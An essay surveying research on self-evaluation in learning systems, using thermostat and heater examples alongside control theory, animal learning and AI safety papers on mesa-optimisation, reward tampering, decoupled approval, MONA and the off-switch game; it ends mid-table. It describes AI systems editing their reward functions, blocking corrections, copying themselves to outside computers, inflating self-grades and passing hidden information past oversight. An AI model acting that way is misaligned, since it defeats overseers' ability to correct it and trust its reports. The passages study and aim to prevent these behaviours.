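An engineer built the critic heater's search on purpose. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which prompted Demski's essay on selection and control, examines what would happen if training produced such a search without anyone intending it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because only its designer did any searching. By this definition the critic heater is an optimiser and the thermostat is not. The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, so observing the system's behaviour isn't enough to tell whether it is an optimiser.

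Training is an optimiser, because it searches through possible networks for one that does well on the *base objective*, such as reward. If the resulting network also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser*, and whatever it searches for is its *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever produced good results in training, rather than something a programmer wrote.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a toy example of a maze in which reaching a door earns a reward. All the doors in training are red, so a network that looks for routes to doors and a network that looks for routes to red things will do equally well. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the second network might plan a good route to a red object instead of a door. Its ability to plan would carry over, but its objective would no longer match the reward.

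This error differs from the noise in the optimiser's curse. Being red predicts the reward perfectly throughout training, so more training in the same mazes would not reveal the mistake. Shrinkage wouldn't help either if the network had learned its prior from those mazes.

Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who pursue other aims and sometimes decide not to have children. They offer this only as an illustration and warn that it wouldn't stand up to close scrutiny. They assume that a system with an internal search will pursue a coherent objective, but admit that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. In 2019 they judged that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that the conditions under which training would produce one were very poorly understood.

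The paper clearly explains how a second objective could arise, but the explanation depends on search, so it doesn't apply to the filtering heater.

### Plans that the reward function hasn't scored

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related argument about systems that do have a critic. In *Reward Function Design*, he points out that such a system generally uses its learned critic to evaluate a complicated plan, and the reward function plays no part until the system acts. Training makes the critic approximate the reward in familiar situations, but an inventive plan is likely to lead to unfamiliar ones.

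The reward can correct the critic after the system has carried out a plan. That is soon enough if the plan only leaves a bathroom cold. Byrnes is concerned with plans for which the correction would come too late, such as copying the system to an outside computer or editing the reward function.

A critic may overrate some unfamiliar plans and underrate others. Under the optimiser's curse, the system tends to carry out the overrated plans, and the results reveal the error. It leaves the underrated ones alone, so it may never get the evidence that would correct their scores.

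Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from people, assuming that human brains also learn a critic from a built-in reward function. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug even though it would feel good. Byrnes describes this as the critic winning against the reward function. An alcoholic who takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, goes further and in effect edits the reward function to match the critic. The person may be very glad of the change, but a programmer who had written the reward function would find the system's behaviour hard to predict.

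The critic in this example may not conflict with the reward. A critic is supposed to predict all future reward, and addiction often brings a lot of misery, so an accurate critic may rate refusing the drug above taking it. The example shows more clearly that a system can act against the immediate reward because of a prediction about future reward, which the thermostat can't do.

Byrnes also sees the opposite danger, that a critic which matches the reward function too closely will find any loopholes in it. For example, a system that gets its reward from human feedback might learn to coerce people into giving good feedback. A gap between internal evaluation and external reward can therefore protect the designer's intentions as well as defeat them. One could preserve the gap by stopping updates to the critic before it becomes that accurate, but Byrnes thinks a single cut-off for all learning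 is too crude, and that more selective limits bring problems of their own.

### Reflection on one's own values

The internal evaluation discussed so far ranks actions or plans, but a more capable system might also evaluate its own goals. Some alignment researchers distinguish good behaviour that would survive this kind of reflection from good behaviour that would not.

Proponents of this view expect reflection because long tasks require the ability to step back, which means dropping an approach that isn't working and returning to the larger goal to find another. A mathematician does this when a proof fails, and so does someone who has been looking for a light switch on the wrong wall. Since the skill is useful at every level of a task, training might make it very general. The most efficient rule would be to step back exactly when doing so would change the plan.

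Suppose an AI system follows instructions because of several learned values that conflict in cases it has never considered. If thinking through those conflicts would lead it to stop following instructions, the efficient rule requires it to think them through. The values it ends up with could depend on details of its training that nobody checked.

This argument has several steps that must all hold. If there were four, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all four held would be 41 per cent. People are also a counterexample, since they can abandon a failing approach within minutes but may spend years in a career that a week's thought would have persuaded them to leave. A possible answer is that careers seldom fail clearly enough to make people reconsider them, whereas an AI system doing difficult research would often fail and have to reconsider. The argument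 relies heavily on intuitions about how the skill of reconsidering would generalise.

The possibility this view describes depends on a strong form of self-evaluation, in which a system can evaluate its own standards. The thermostat can't evaluate whether 20 °C is the right target. The heater with a learned critic can't either, because its critic ranks boiler settings but can't rank the ratings it learned from.

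### Selection inside the organism

Philosophers reached a similar picture through the study of animal learning. The psychologist Edward Thorndike's *law of effect* holds that animals tend to repeat actions that have had good results. In *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (1975), Dennett began with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and another to choose among them, by which Valéry meant two activities within one person. Dennett compared this with natural selection, which also needs a source of variants and something that selects. He also insisted that a theory can't explain intelligence by assuming an intelligent chooser inside, so the choosing must eventually rest on unintelligent processes.

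In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) describes how Dennett later arranged such processes in a tower. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures can test actions internally and discard the bad ones before trying them. An animal that rejects a jump this way avoids the fall, so the internal test is safer and faster than a real one. But the test can be wrong, and the animal may then attempt a jump it won't survive.

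Dennett's tower shows how selection could move inside an animal, but he argued that natural selection, conditioning and thought are versions of one process at different speeds. That also fits the view that self-evaluating systems and reactive controllers don't differ in kind. The idea that the inner test may come to conflict with the process that built it goes further than Dennett's argument.

Godfrey-Smith doubts that all adaptive learning fits the pattern. Many animals, even the nematode *C. elegans* with its 302 neurons, can learn that one event predicts another without having to try out actions. Researchers have reported learning from the consequences of actions in fewer groups, including bees and crabs, and it probably evolved several times. The two kinds of learning are hard to separate in experiments, and some specialists reject the distinction. If the distinction holds, an animal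 can improve its predictions without any inner selection, much as the filtering heater does.

The philosopher Fred Dretske asked when the meaning of an internal state explains what a system does. The bent metal strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature, and its bending switches on the furnace. But it controls the furnace because an engineer knew what it indicated and wired it up accordingly, so its meaning mattered only to the engineer. Dretske thought that learning could change this. If an animal's internal state comes to control a movement because it indicated something useful in that animal's own past, what it indicates helps explain the animal's behaviour.

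The critic heater comes closer to meeting this standard than the thermostat does, because its critic's predictions come from its own history of ratings. The filtering heater comes no closer than the thermostat, because an engineer decided what its variance should control. An animal that learns from reward would meet the standard even if it never estimated its own reliability. Dretske's distinction is therefore between learned and designed control, and self-evaluating systems include both kinds.

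Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, reserve the word "cognition" for creatures that can detach themselves from the present and consider what isn't happening. A reactive regulator responds when a bodily variable leaves its normal range. An anticipatory one changes the range in advance, as when an animal's heart rate rises at the sight of a predator. More sophisticated creatures compare possible courses of action. A hungry person who shops and cooks instead of getting a quicker takeaway does so because their internal evaluation covers a longer period than the next half hour. Other researchers with a similar theory also apply the word "cognition" to anticipatory regulation.

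They also describe a proposal by Stephan and colleagues for a further layer that monitors how well the body's regulation is working. If regulation keeps failing, this layer may reduce the person's confidence in their ability to cope, so a low evaluation would affect more than the choice of the next action. Stephan and colleagues speculate that this loss of confidence contributes to depression.

However, in the theory behind this work, the *free energy principle*, organisms act to keep only one quantity low, which is roughly how surprising their sensations are given the kind of creature they are. Rewarding states, in this theory, are the states that such a creature expects to occupy. Reflexes and elaborate plans both reduce the same quantity, but over different periods. Corcoran and colleagues thus support a real difference between reacting to the present and comparing possible futures, but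 not the claim that this comparison adds a second goal.

Critics of the principle have asked why an organism wouldn't then sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. The usual answer is that it would get hungry, and hunger is surprising to a creature that expects to be fed. That answer works only if the internal evaluation includes hunger. A robot like Battle's, whose main essential variable is the light level, has much less reason to leave the room.

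## The view that it depends on what the self-evaluation feeds

If Battle had connected the wheeled robot's light check to a warning lamp instead of to the mechanism that redraws its connections, the check would still have produced a result every three seconds. But the robot would have kept its connections whatever the result, so nothing would have favoured the ones that made it spin on the spot.

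On this view, self-evaluation puts no new pressure on a system until the result is used for something, and the kind of pressure depends on that use. The view is therefore consistent with treating a heater that displays a variance as only a controller with more internal state, and a heater with a critic as having a second thing to optimise.

### Four couplings

| What the evaluation does | Example | Predicted pressure on the system | Predicted pressure on the evaluation |
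|---|---|---|---|
| It is only reported | The filtering heater shows its variance on a display | None | None, either upwards or towards accuracy |
| It gates an action | The filtering heater asks the occupant to check a wall thermometer when its variance is high | Towards caution when the variance is high | Towards whichever side of the threshold earns more reward, if training can change the figure |
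| It drives planning or learning | The critic heater picks the setting with the highest predicted ratings | Towards settings that the critic overrates | Towards accuracy for the settings the heater tries, because ratings correct the critic |
| It is the reward | The self-grading heater learns from its own marks | Towards days that earn high marks, comfortable or not | Upwards, if the heater can influence the grading program or its log |

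A gate can make a system ask for help, do nothing, or spend longer planning. The filtering heater's variance comes from a formula, so the reward can't change it. But suppose a network trained on the occupant's ratings estimates the chance that the heater's temperature guess is badly wrong, and the heater asks for help whenever this estimate exceeds 10 per cent. A question causes one point of annoyance, and acting on a bad guess causes four, so asking is worthwhile only if the true chance of a bad guess is above 25 per cent. When the true chance is 20 per cent, training will tend to push the estimate below 10 per cent, because the heater gets better ratings if it doesn't ask. This makes the estimate wrong but the decision right. An engineer could avoid this by moving the threshold, or by rewarding the estimate separately for its accuracy.

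### Reading incentives from a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* helps an engineer work out such pressures before building the system. Its nodes are joined by arrows that never form a loop. A square *decision node* stands for a choice the system makes, a diamond *utility node* for what the system maximises, and a round *chance node* for anything else that matters. An arrow into a chance or utility node shows something that can affect that node. An arrow into a decision node shows what information the system has when it makes that choice.

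Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define an incentive to control a variable X as a means to utility. Let U be the utility that follows from the system's decision, and let U′ be the utility if X took the value it would have had after some other decision, while everything else stayed on its actual course. If o is what the system observes before choosing, there is an incentive to control X when every optimal policy gives

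E[U′ | o] ≠ E[U | o].

They proved that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

One example is a program that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Posts affect a user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the program may have an incentive to make people's opinions more predictable. In a redesigned version, the reward is the number of clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The posts may still change people's opinions, but those opinions don't affect the reward.

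Now consider two houses with the same heater and the same midnight grading program. In the first, the heater learns from the occupant's ratings and the program's mark only appears on a display. The diagram has two branches:

boiler settings → temperatures → comfort → occupant's rating (utility)

boiler settings → temperatures → log → mark → display

No arrow leaves the display. The mark is not on any path to utility, so the heater has no incentive to control it. In the second house, the mark is the reward:

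boiler settings → temperatures → log → mark (utility)

boiler settings → temperatures → comfort → use of the override → log

The heater may now have an incentive to control everything the program reads. Comfort still affects utility, but only because uncomfortable people use the override. If the override breaks, comfort no longer affects utility, and the heater could get the highest score by keeping only the room with the sensor warm.

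In the first house, marks may still rise as the heater learns, because comfortable days tend to earn good marks. This is a side effect, since the heater would learn the same habits with the display unplugged. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention using a similar condition, that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve utility. Under this definition, the first heater would not count as raising its marks intentionally.

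The diagrams are better at ruling out incentives than at confirming them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) stress in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an arrow shows only a possible influence. If the grading program gave every day a 7, the second house would have the same diagram but no incentive to control the mark. The diagrams also can't show which of two incentives is stronger.

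### Judging the future by the present reward function

Suppose the self-grading heater can also make plans and install software. Its present grading program would give a warm house 8 points a day and a cold one 2. A replacement program would give every day 10. If the heater adds up the points it will receive over 30 days, heating the house scores 240, while installing the replacement and switching off the boiler scores 300. A designer can change this by having the present program grade the temperatures the heater predicts for each plan. Heating the house still scores 240, but the other plan scores only 60.

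In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t and Θₜ the version of the reward function in place then. For a system planning at time k, the designer replaces

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) with Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

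The system can't influence Θₖ, because that version is already in place when it chooses. Later versions no longer enter the sum directly.

They can still matter indirectly. If the manufacturer sends a corrected grading program next week, the heater will use it to choose settings that the present program might grade poorly. A heater that takes this into account has a reason to block the correction. One that plans as if it would always use the present program has no such reason, but it also has no reason to protect the program from accidental damage. *The Veto Variable* (2026), summarising earlier proofs, also lists this kind of indifference as a risk.

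Everitt and colleagues compared the best policies for these designs in a small grid world. The intended task is to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. The agent can change the rewards by standing on certain squares, and visiting a user corrects them. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the rewards so that rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both. An agent that evaluates outcomes with its current reward function and anticipates later changes to it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that uses the current function but ignores later changes walks over the user's square, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

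This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices, and that it scores states of the world but not later versions of itself. The first assumption can fail if others can inspect the function, since the agent might then rewrite the function to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Present-function optimisation also doesn't stop the heater from cheating through the log, since warming only the sensor's room would still earn a good mark from the present program. Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the system's own beliefs about the world instead. If the heater's model of the house is accurate, it will represent the bedrooms as cold even when the log looks good, and a reward function that reads the model can give the day a low mark. This requires the reward function to interpret the model correctly and some observation to reveal occasionally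 how warm the bedrooms are. Then feeding an internal state into the reward removes an incentive to cheat, so the last row of the table depends on which internal state it is and what can change it.

### Feedback on actions not taken

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) try to prevent an action from influencing its own feedback. Their system learns from *approval*, a supervisor's score for an action, which takes the action's long-term consequences into account. In each situation, the system draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and uses the score only to adjust how likely the scored action is.

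Suppose a heater is equally likely to warm the house or interfere with the feedback device. The occupant's true approval is 1 for warming and 0 for interfering, but interfering adds 10 to the next score the device records. If the heater gets feedback on the action it took, warming earns 1 and interfering earns 10. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 points are added half the time, whichever action the occupant is scoring, so warming averages 1 + 5 = 6 and interfering averages 0 + 5 = 5. Warming therefore scores 1 more than interfering, as it would without interference.

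The general proof uses the same kind of learning update as before. Let k be the scored action, δ its true approval and c the amount that interference adds. Because k is independent of the action taken, and so of c,

E[(δ + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last factor is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1. Interference therefore does not change the average update, although it can make individual updates noisier.

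Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Movable blocks store the agent's feedback, so it can falsify the feedback by moving them. An ordinary learner tampered in 78 per cent of episodes. Learning from approval reduced this to 26 per cent, and decoupling reduced it further to 12 per cent. With another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 18 per cent to 6 per cent, the same rate as for an agent trained on feedback it couldn't touch. Much of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that maximises only its next approval score gains nothing by setting up later chances to tamper, though it may still tamper when a chance arises. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, which is probably a more reliable supervisor than a person would be.

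The proof also requires interference to raise every score by the same amount. Suppose instead that the heater interferes by showing the occupant a message that makes such messages seem like a good idea. If this adds 10 points only when the occupant is scoring messages, the messages average 5 while warming stays at 1, and training favours the messages. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing actions* and think their assumption of equal increases is too strong for many real settings.

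### Paths missing from the diagram

In the first house, the display fed into nothing else, but people could still act on the mark it showed. An occupant who sees a 9 every morning may start to rate the heating more generously. The manufacturer may also use the logs with the highest marks to train next year's heater. Either would connect the mark to something that shapes the heater's behaviour.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) compares self-grades that set the reward with self-grades that training ignored. Africa and Ting raise this objection to their own design. A capable model might recognise that its grades influence people's trust, deployment decisions or the choice of future training data, and inflate the grades even if they have no direct effect on its reward. Foresight isn't always necessary, as the manufacturer's logs show, because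 outer selection can favour inflated marks without any heater representing that fact.

The diagram therefore has to show the real causal structure, which may differ from the one the designer intended. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) had already noted that standard models treat an agent as separate from its environment, although a real environment can change the agent by means other than its observations.

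A small change in training can also restore an incentive that a designer has removed. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) rewarded each step of a task based on its immediate result and an overseer's forecast of its usefulness, so that a model gained nothing from rewards at later steps. In one test, they replaced the forecast with the outcome of letting a fixed model finish the task. The trained model then learned to pass hidden information to the fixed one, and the cheating returned.

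Even a correct diagram of the objective may not be enough to predict how a system will behave. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that changing only the learning algorithm can lead a system to act on an incentive it had not acted on before. When they added a second process that adjusted how a simulated recommender learned, the recommender scored better by changing its users.

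A defender of this view can reply that these are mistakes about which couplings exist. If displayed marks affect next year's training, they are not only reported, and the view predicts that they will rise. It also predicts that a route that reaches neither training nor planning will have no effect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) adopts the same principle for AI agents, that an incentive outside the agent's decision problem doesn't change its behaviour.

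Engineers can test for some arrows, which limits how freely defenders of this reply can explain inflated marks by imagining another one. The manufacturer could display random marks in a few hundred houses and check whether the occupants' ratings follow them. *Resist and Update* (2026) applies a related idea inside language models, changing internal activations to find where pressure unrelated to the evidence affects a reported answer or confidence level. Such tests can find an arrow that already exists, but not one that the manufacturer creates later by reusing the logs.

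A correct diagram also doesn't show what a system has already learned. Farquhar and colleagues note that their method removes the training incentive to cheat over several steps, but a model might still cheat for other reasons. Similarly, a heater that has learned from its own marks for years might keep producing days that earn high marks after an engineer disconnects the marks from its reward. New ratings could eventually retrain it, but until then, predicting its behaviour requires knowing what it learned when the marks still affected its reward.

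## When uncertainty changes the best action

The filtering heater keeps a variance as a measure of its uncertainty, but the rule that controls its boiler never uses it. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. In some tasks, even the best possible controller acts without using its own uncertainty, which is consistent with the view that self-evaluation makes no difference in kind. In other tasks, the best controller takes actions that produce a worse result now but more information for later. A thermostat can face the same task, but it cannot determine when the information would justify the worse result.

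### Acting as if the estimate were true

Suppose a heat pump can warm or cool a room by any amount. Let x be the room's deviation from 20 °C, and let its deviation an hour later be

x′ = ax + bu + v,

where u is the pump's output and v a random disturbance with variance Q. The hour's cost is x′² + ru², which counts both discomfort and electricity. A Kalman filter supplies a guess x̂ with variance P. Averaged over what the temperature might really be, the cost is

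(ax̂ + bu)² + ru² + a²P + Q.

Uncertainty raises the hour's expected cost, but P appears only in a term that doesn't contain u. The best output is therefore −abx̂/(b² + r), the formula for a known temperature with the guess put in its place. If a, b and r are all 1 and the guess is that the temperature is one degree too low, the best output is 0.5 whether P is 0.2 or 1. The expected cost, leaving out Q, is 0.7 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

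Even over many hours, the pump's present output doesn't change later variances, so they don't affect which output is best. The filter includes the heat the pump added in its next prediction, so the output shifts the room temperature and the estimate equally and leaves the error between them unchanged.

Control theorists call this property *certainty equivalence*. It holds when the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve). Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, trace the term to economists of the 1950s. They note that with linear sensors, estimation and control can still be handled separately when the noise isn't Gaussian, although the best estimate is then no longer a linear function of the readings.

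The quadratic cost also matters. The heater for the frail occupant had to limit the risk of a cold room, so it needed the variance of its temperature estimate, but only to determine how cautious to be. Its actions did not affect how accurately it could estimate the temperature later.

### Caution and probing

A controller may also be uncertain how strongly its actions affect the system. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) analyses the equation above with a known temperature and an unknown b, to which the controller assigns mean μ and variance σ². The output u multiplies any error in b, so the expected cost includes σ²u², and large outputs become risky.

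Suppose the room is two degrees too cold, a and μ are 1, electricity is free and σ² is 9. A certainty-equivalent controller treats b as 1 and sets the output to 2. Ignoring the disturbance, its expected cost is 36, compared with 4 for doing nothing. The best output for a single hour is 0.2, with an expected cost of 3.6.

This caution slows the controller's learning about b. If the disturbance has variance 1, an output of 0.2 reduces the variance of b from 9 to about 6.6, while an output of 2 would have reduced it to about 0.24. When the controller is more uncertain about b, it acts less and so learns less. In extreme cases it hardly acts at all, however cold the room gets. Control theorists call this the *turn-off phenomenon*.

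The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described the underlying problem in 1960 and 1961. An action has a *dual effect* if it influences both the world and how much the controller will know later. *Dual control* takes both effects into account, and *probing* is acting partly to gain information. Klenske and Hennig point out that probing can help only if at least two decisions remain, since after the last action there is no later decision for the information to improve.

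Computing the best compromise is practically impossible for most problems, because each action changes later beliefs, which change later actions. Engineers use approximations instead, and one of the oldest is to add a small test signal to the controls. The controller gets information without calculating its value, because an engineer has already judged that some probing would improve control. The task incentive therefore reaches the system through outer selection.

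Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the expected cost into a deterministic part, a caution term for uncertainty that the present action can't reduce, and a probing term for uncertainty that it can. They then compared several controllers on a problem with two decisions. In one case, a constant push of 3.5 per step drove the state away from its target. The input was as likely to push the state up as down, so the controller's estimate of b, the input's effect on the state, was 0. The certainty-equivalent input was therefore also 0, and its average cost over 10,000 simulated runs was 24.10. The best first input, 1.67, had a cost of 17.60. Its immediate effect was as likely to be bad as good, but the result showed which way the input moved the state before the second decision had to be made.

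That case was unusual. In five of the other six, the best first input was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one, so caution mattered more than probing. The sixth didn't penalise the state after the first step, so experimenting carried little penalty. Bar-Shalom and Tse also found that sophisticated controllers didn't always beat simple ones, though they thought the short horizon partly explained this. In most of their cases, the simple controllers' inputs happened to produce useful information even though they served other purposes.

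### The theorem of Bar-Shalom and Tse

In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) looked for the conditions under which probing has no benefit. They distinguished controllers that learn passively, using whatever readings arrive, from those that learn actively by choosing informative actions. Active learning requires actions to have a dual effect, meaning that they influence both the system's state and the uncertainty about it.

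Their theorem assumes linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, but allows almost any kind of sensor. Under these conditions, certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if past actions don't affect the variance of the controller's present estimation error. If actions can't change how accurate the controller's later estimates will be, there is no reason to choose them for that purpose. More surprisingly, whenever actions do affect that accuracy, the best controller takes advantage of the effect for some set of cost weights.

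Derpich and Yüksel showed that this other half is false. Bar-Shalom and Tse's proof divides the future cost into a part that the certainty-equivalent input minimises and a remainder that depends on future uncertainty. If certainty equivalence always holds, either the input has no effect on the remainder, or the certainty-equivalent input minimises the remainder too. Bar-Shalom and Tse dismissed the second case because the certainty-equivalent input changes with the cost of control and the remainder does not. But that input is a multiple of the estimate, so when the estimate is 0, the input is 0 at any cost of control and can also minimise the remainder.

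Their counterexample uses a sensor that gives no information at odd times and shows only whether the state is above or below zero at even times. The state starts with mean 0 and variance 1, so the certainty-equivalent input is 0. Suppose the dynamics add the input and a disturbance of variance 1 to the state. With an input of 0, the next state has mean 0 and variance 2, and either sign is equally likely. Learning the sign reduces the average variance to about 0.73. With an input of 1.41, the next state would probably be positive, so its sign would reveal less and leave an average variance of about 1.12. The input therefore has a dual effect, but the controller faces no trade-off because the certainty-equivalent input is also the most informative.

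The original condition for certainty equivalence required that no possible sequence of actions affect future errors. Derpich and Yüksel showed that a weaker condition is enough. Future errors must be unaffected only by the choice among policies in some set that contains the certainty-equivalent policy and an optimal one. In their example, a sensor is perfect within a certain range and noisy outside it. An extreme input could drive the state out of range and increase uncertainty, but a sensible controller always keeps the state within range, so this possibility doesn't change the best policy.

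Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson (2014), in *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control*, studied systems where a sensor sends compressed readings to a controller, whose actions can affect how accurate later readings will be. They found that even with this effect, if the engineer can design both the compression and the controller freely, at least one optimal design uses certainty-equivalent control. If the engineer must choose from a restricted set of designs, for example because the controller must hold its output constant between messages, certainty equivalence may no longer be optimal.

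To tell whether a task rewards probing, an observer therefore needs to know both whether actions change the system's uncertainty and how much that uncertainty will hurt its performance.

### The cost of not knowing

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, a paper from October 2026, examine that cost directly. In their model, a controller chooses a number u and then observes

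y = θu + e,

where θ is unknown and e is noise with variance 1. One of their examples has the cost (u − θ)², so the controller wants u to match θ. If it believes that θ has mean m and variance P, its expected cost for the step is (u − m)² + P, and after the observation the variance falls to P/(1 + Pu²).

Let m be 0 and P be 1. The certainty-equivalent input is 0, but then y is pure noise and the controller learns nothing from it. It will therefore choose 0 at every later step too, at an expected cost of 1 per step. An input of 1 has an expected cost of 2 at the first step but halves the variance. The table shows the expected costs if the controller chooses the first input deliberately and then always uses its latest estimate.

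| First input | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total for two steps | Total for three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.64 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 2.12 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 2.50 | 2.92 |

Over two steps, the best first input is 0, because an input of u adds u² to the first cost and takes only u²/(1 + u²) off the second. Over three steps, the controller can use the information from the first input twice, and an input of 1 gives a slightly lower total cost than 0. That advantage depends on what the controller also learns at the second step. Its estimate is almost certainly no longer 0 by then, so even a certainty-equivalent input is informative. If the variance had stayed at 0.5, the total would have been exactly 3, the same as for a first input of 0. A first input of 0.64 does better than either 0 or 1.

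The result also depends on the initial estimate. If m were 1 instead of 0, probing would lower the total cost over two steps. The best first input would be about 1.2, with a total cost of 1.45, compared with 1.50 for the certainty-equivalent input. Moving slightly away from an input of 1 adds very little to the first step's cost, and the extra information reduces the second step's cost by more.

Wang and colleagues then ask which part of the future cost makes probing worthwhile. Let J(m, P) be the expected cost of all later steps, and let J₀(θ) be what those steps would cost if the controller knew θ exactly. They write

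J(m, P) = E[J₀(θ)] + D(m, P),

where the average is over the controller's present belief about θ. The first term is what the future would cost on average if someone were about to reveal θ. An action can't change it in expectation, because Bayesian updating leaves the average belief unchanged. D is what remains, the added cost of not knowing, and the whole incentive to explore lies in it. If D is zero everywhere, the certainty-equivalent input is best at that step, even though the input changes the variance.

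For example, suppose J = m² + λP, where m and P are the mean and variance of θ. The average of θ² is m² + P, so the difference between J and this average is D = (λ − 1)P. With λ = 1, the controller can ignore the effect of its input on the variance. With λ = 2, it should usually choose larger, more informative inputs than it would under certainty equivalence, and with λ = 0.5 it should choose smaller ones and avoid learning.

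If J were the true cost of an optimal future, a controller would never be better off avoiding information, since it could always ignore what it learned. But Wang and colleagues allow J to be an approximation, and a critic learned from experience is one. A critic with λ = 0.5 would steer the system away from informative actions even though the task gave it no reason to avoid them. That incentive would come from the system's internal evaluation, which is the kind of pressure the second-thing-to-optimise view predicts.

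The analysis covers one decision at a time, with a single unknown number and a single input. It doesn't solve the problem over many steps, and it leaves systems with several inputs for future work.

### Sensors that work better in some places

Certainty equivalence has a counterpart in research on the free energy principle. *Active inference*, an approach to behaviour based on the principle, scores a plan on how well its predicted observations match the agent's preferences and on how much information it is likely to provide. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, proved that active inference agents don't explore in linear Gaussian systems. The terms that should produce exploration are the same for every plan, so the agent only steers towards its preferred observations.

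Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, a preprint from July 2026, looks for a small change that brings exploration back. With a single state and a direct reading of it, the expected information from the next reading is

½ ln((Σ + R)/R),

where Σ is the variance before the reading and R the variance of the sensor's noise. The result is in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. The predicted position doesn't appear in the formula. An action that only moves the state therefore can't affect how much the agent learns, which is also why the heat pump's output had no effect on the filter's variance.

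Corva's example has a predicted variance of 2 and a choice between staying at 0 and moving to 2. If the noise variance R is always 1, either action yields ½ ln 3, or about 0.55 nats. If the noise instead grows with distance, so that R = 1 + x², the agent still expects 0.55 nats at 0, where R is 1. At 2, R is 5 and the agent expects only ½ ln(7/5), or about 0.17 nats. The variance after the reading would be about 0.67 at 0 and 1.43 at 2. Many sensors behave like this, and people respond to it when they walk closer to read a sign or turn on a light before searching a room.

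These figures are approximate because the filter calculates the noise as if the state were exactly where the agent expects it to be. The state has a variance of 2 in both cases, so the noise actually averages 3 when the expected state is 0 and 7 when it is 2. The direction of the effect seems reliable, since a sensor that gets worse with distance gives an agent a reason to stay close, but the exact ratio between the two actions is less reliable.

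Corva argues that restoring an interest in information is the same as introducing a dual effect. That is true of what the agent can learn, but dual control and active inference value learning differently. In dual control, information has value only if it improves later control, so the controller has no reason to seek any on its last move. An active-inference agent's score includes information gain directly, so on its last move it might stay at 0 for the better reading even if 2 is more comfortable. If the external reward counts only comfort, the agent loses reward for information it will never use. Whether seeking information serves the task therefore depends on how the designer wrote the score.

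### Uncertainty about the goal

The controllers above have known goals and are uncertain only about the world. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) considers a robot whose goal is to do what its human wants, but which is uncertain exactly what that is. The robot can immediately take an action worth U to the human, which amounts to disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the human decide. A human who makes no mistakes will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative.

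Acting at once is worth the average of U. Waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this comes to

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

If the robot's estimate of the action's utility, U, has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, acting is worth 0.50 and waiting about 0.70. The robot gains by leaving the switch alone because the action has a 31 per cent chance of being harmful, and the human will stop it if it is. The robot treats the human's decision as evidence about U, so it defers for the same kind of reason that a controller probes.

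The gain from waiting depends on how uncertain the robot is. The last column of the table gives the human error rate at which waiting stops being worthwhile, assuming the human is equally likely to make the wrong decision whatever is at stake.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Error rate that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
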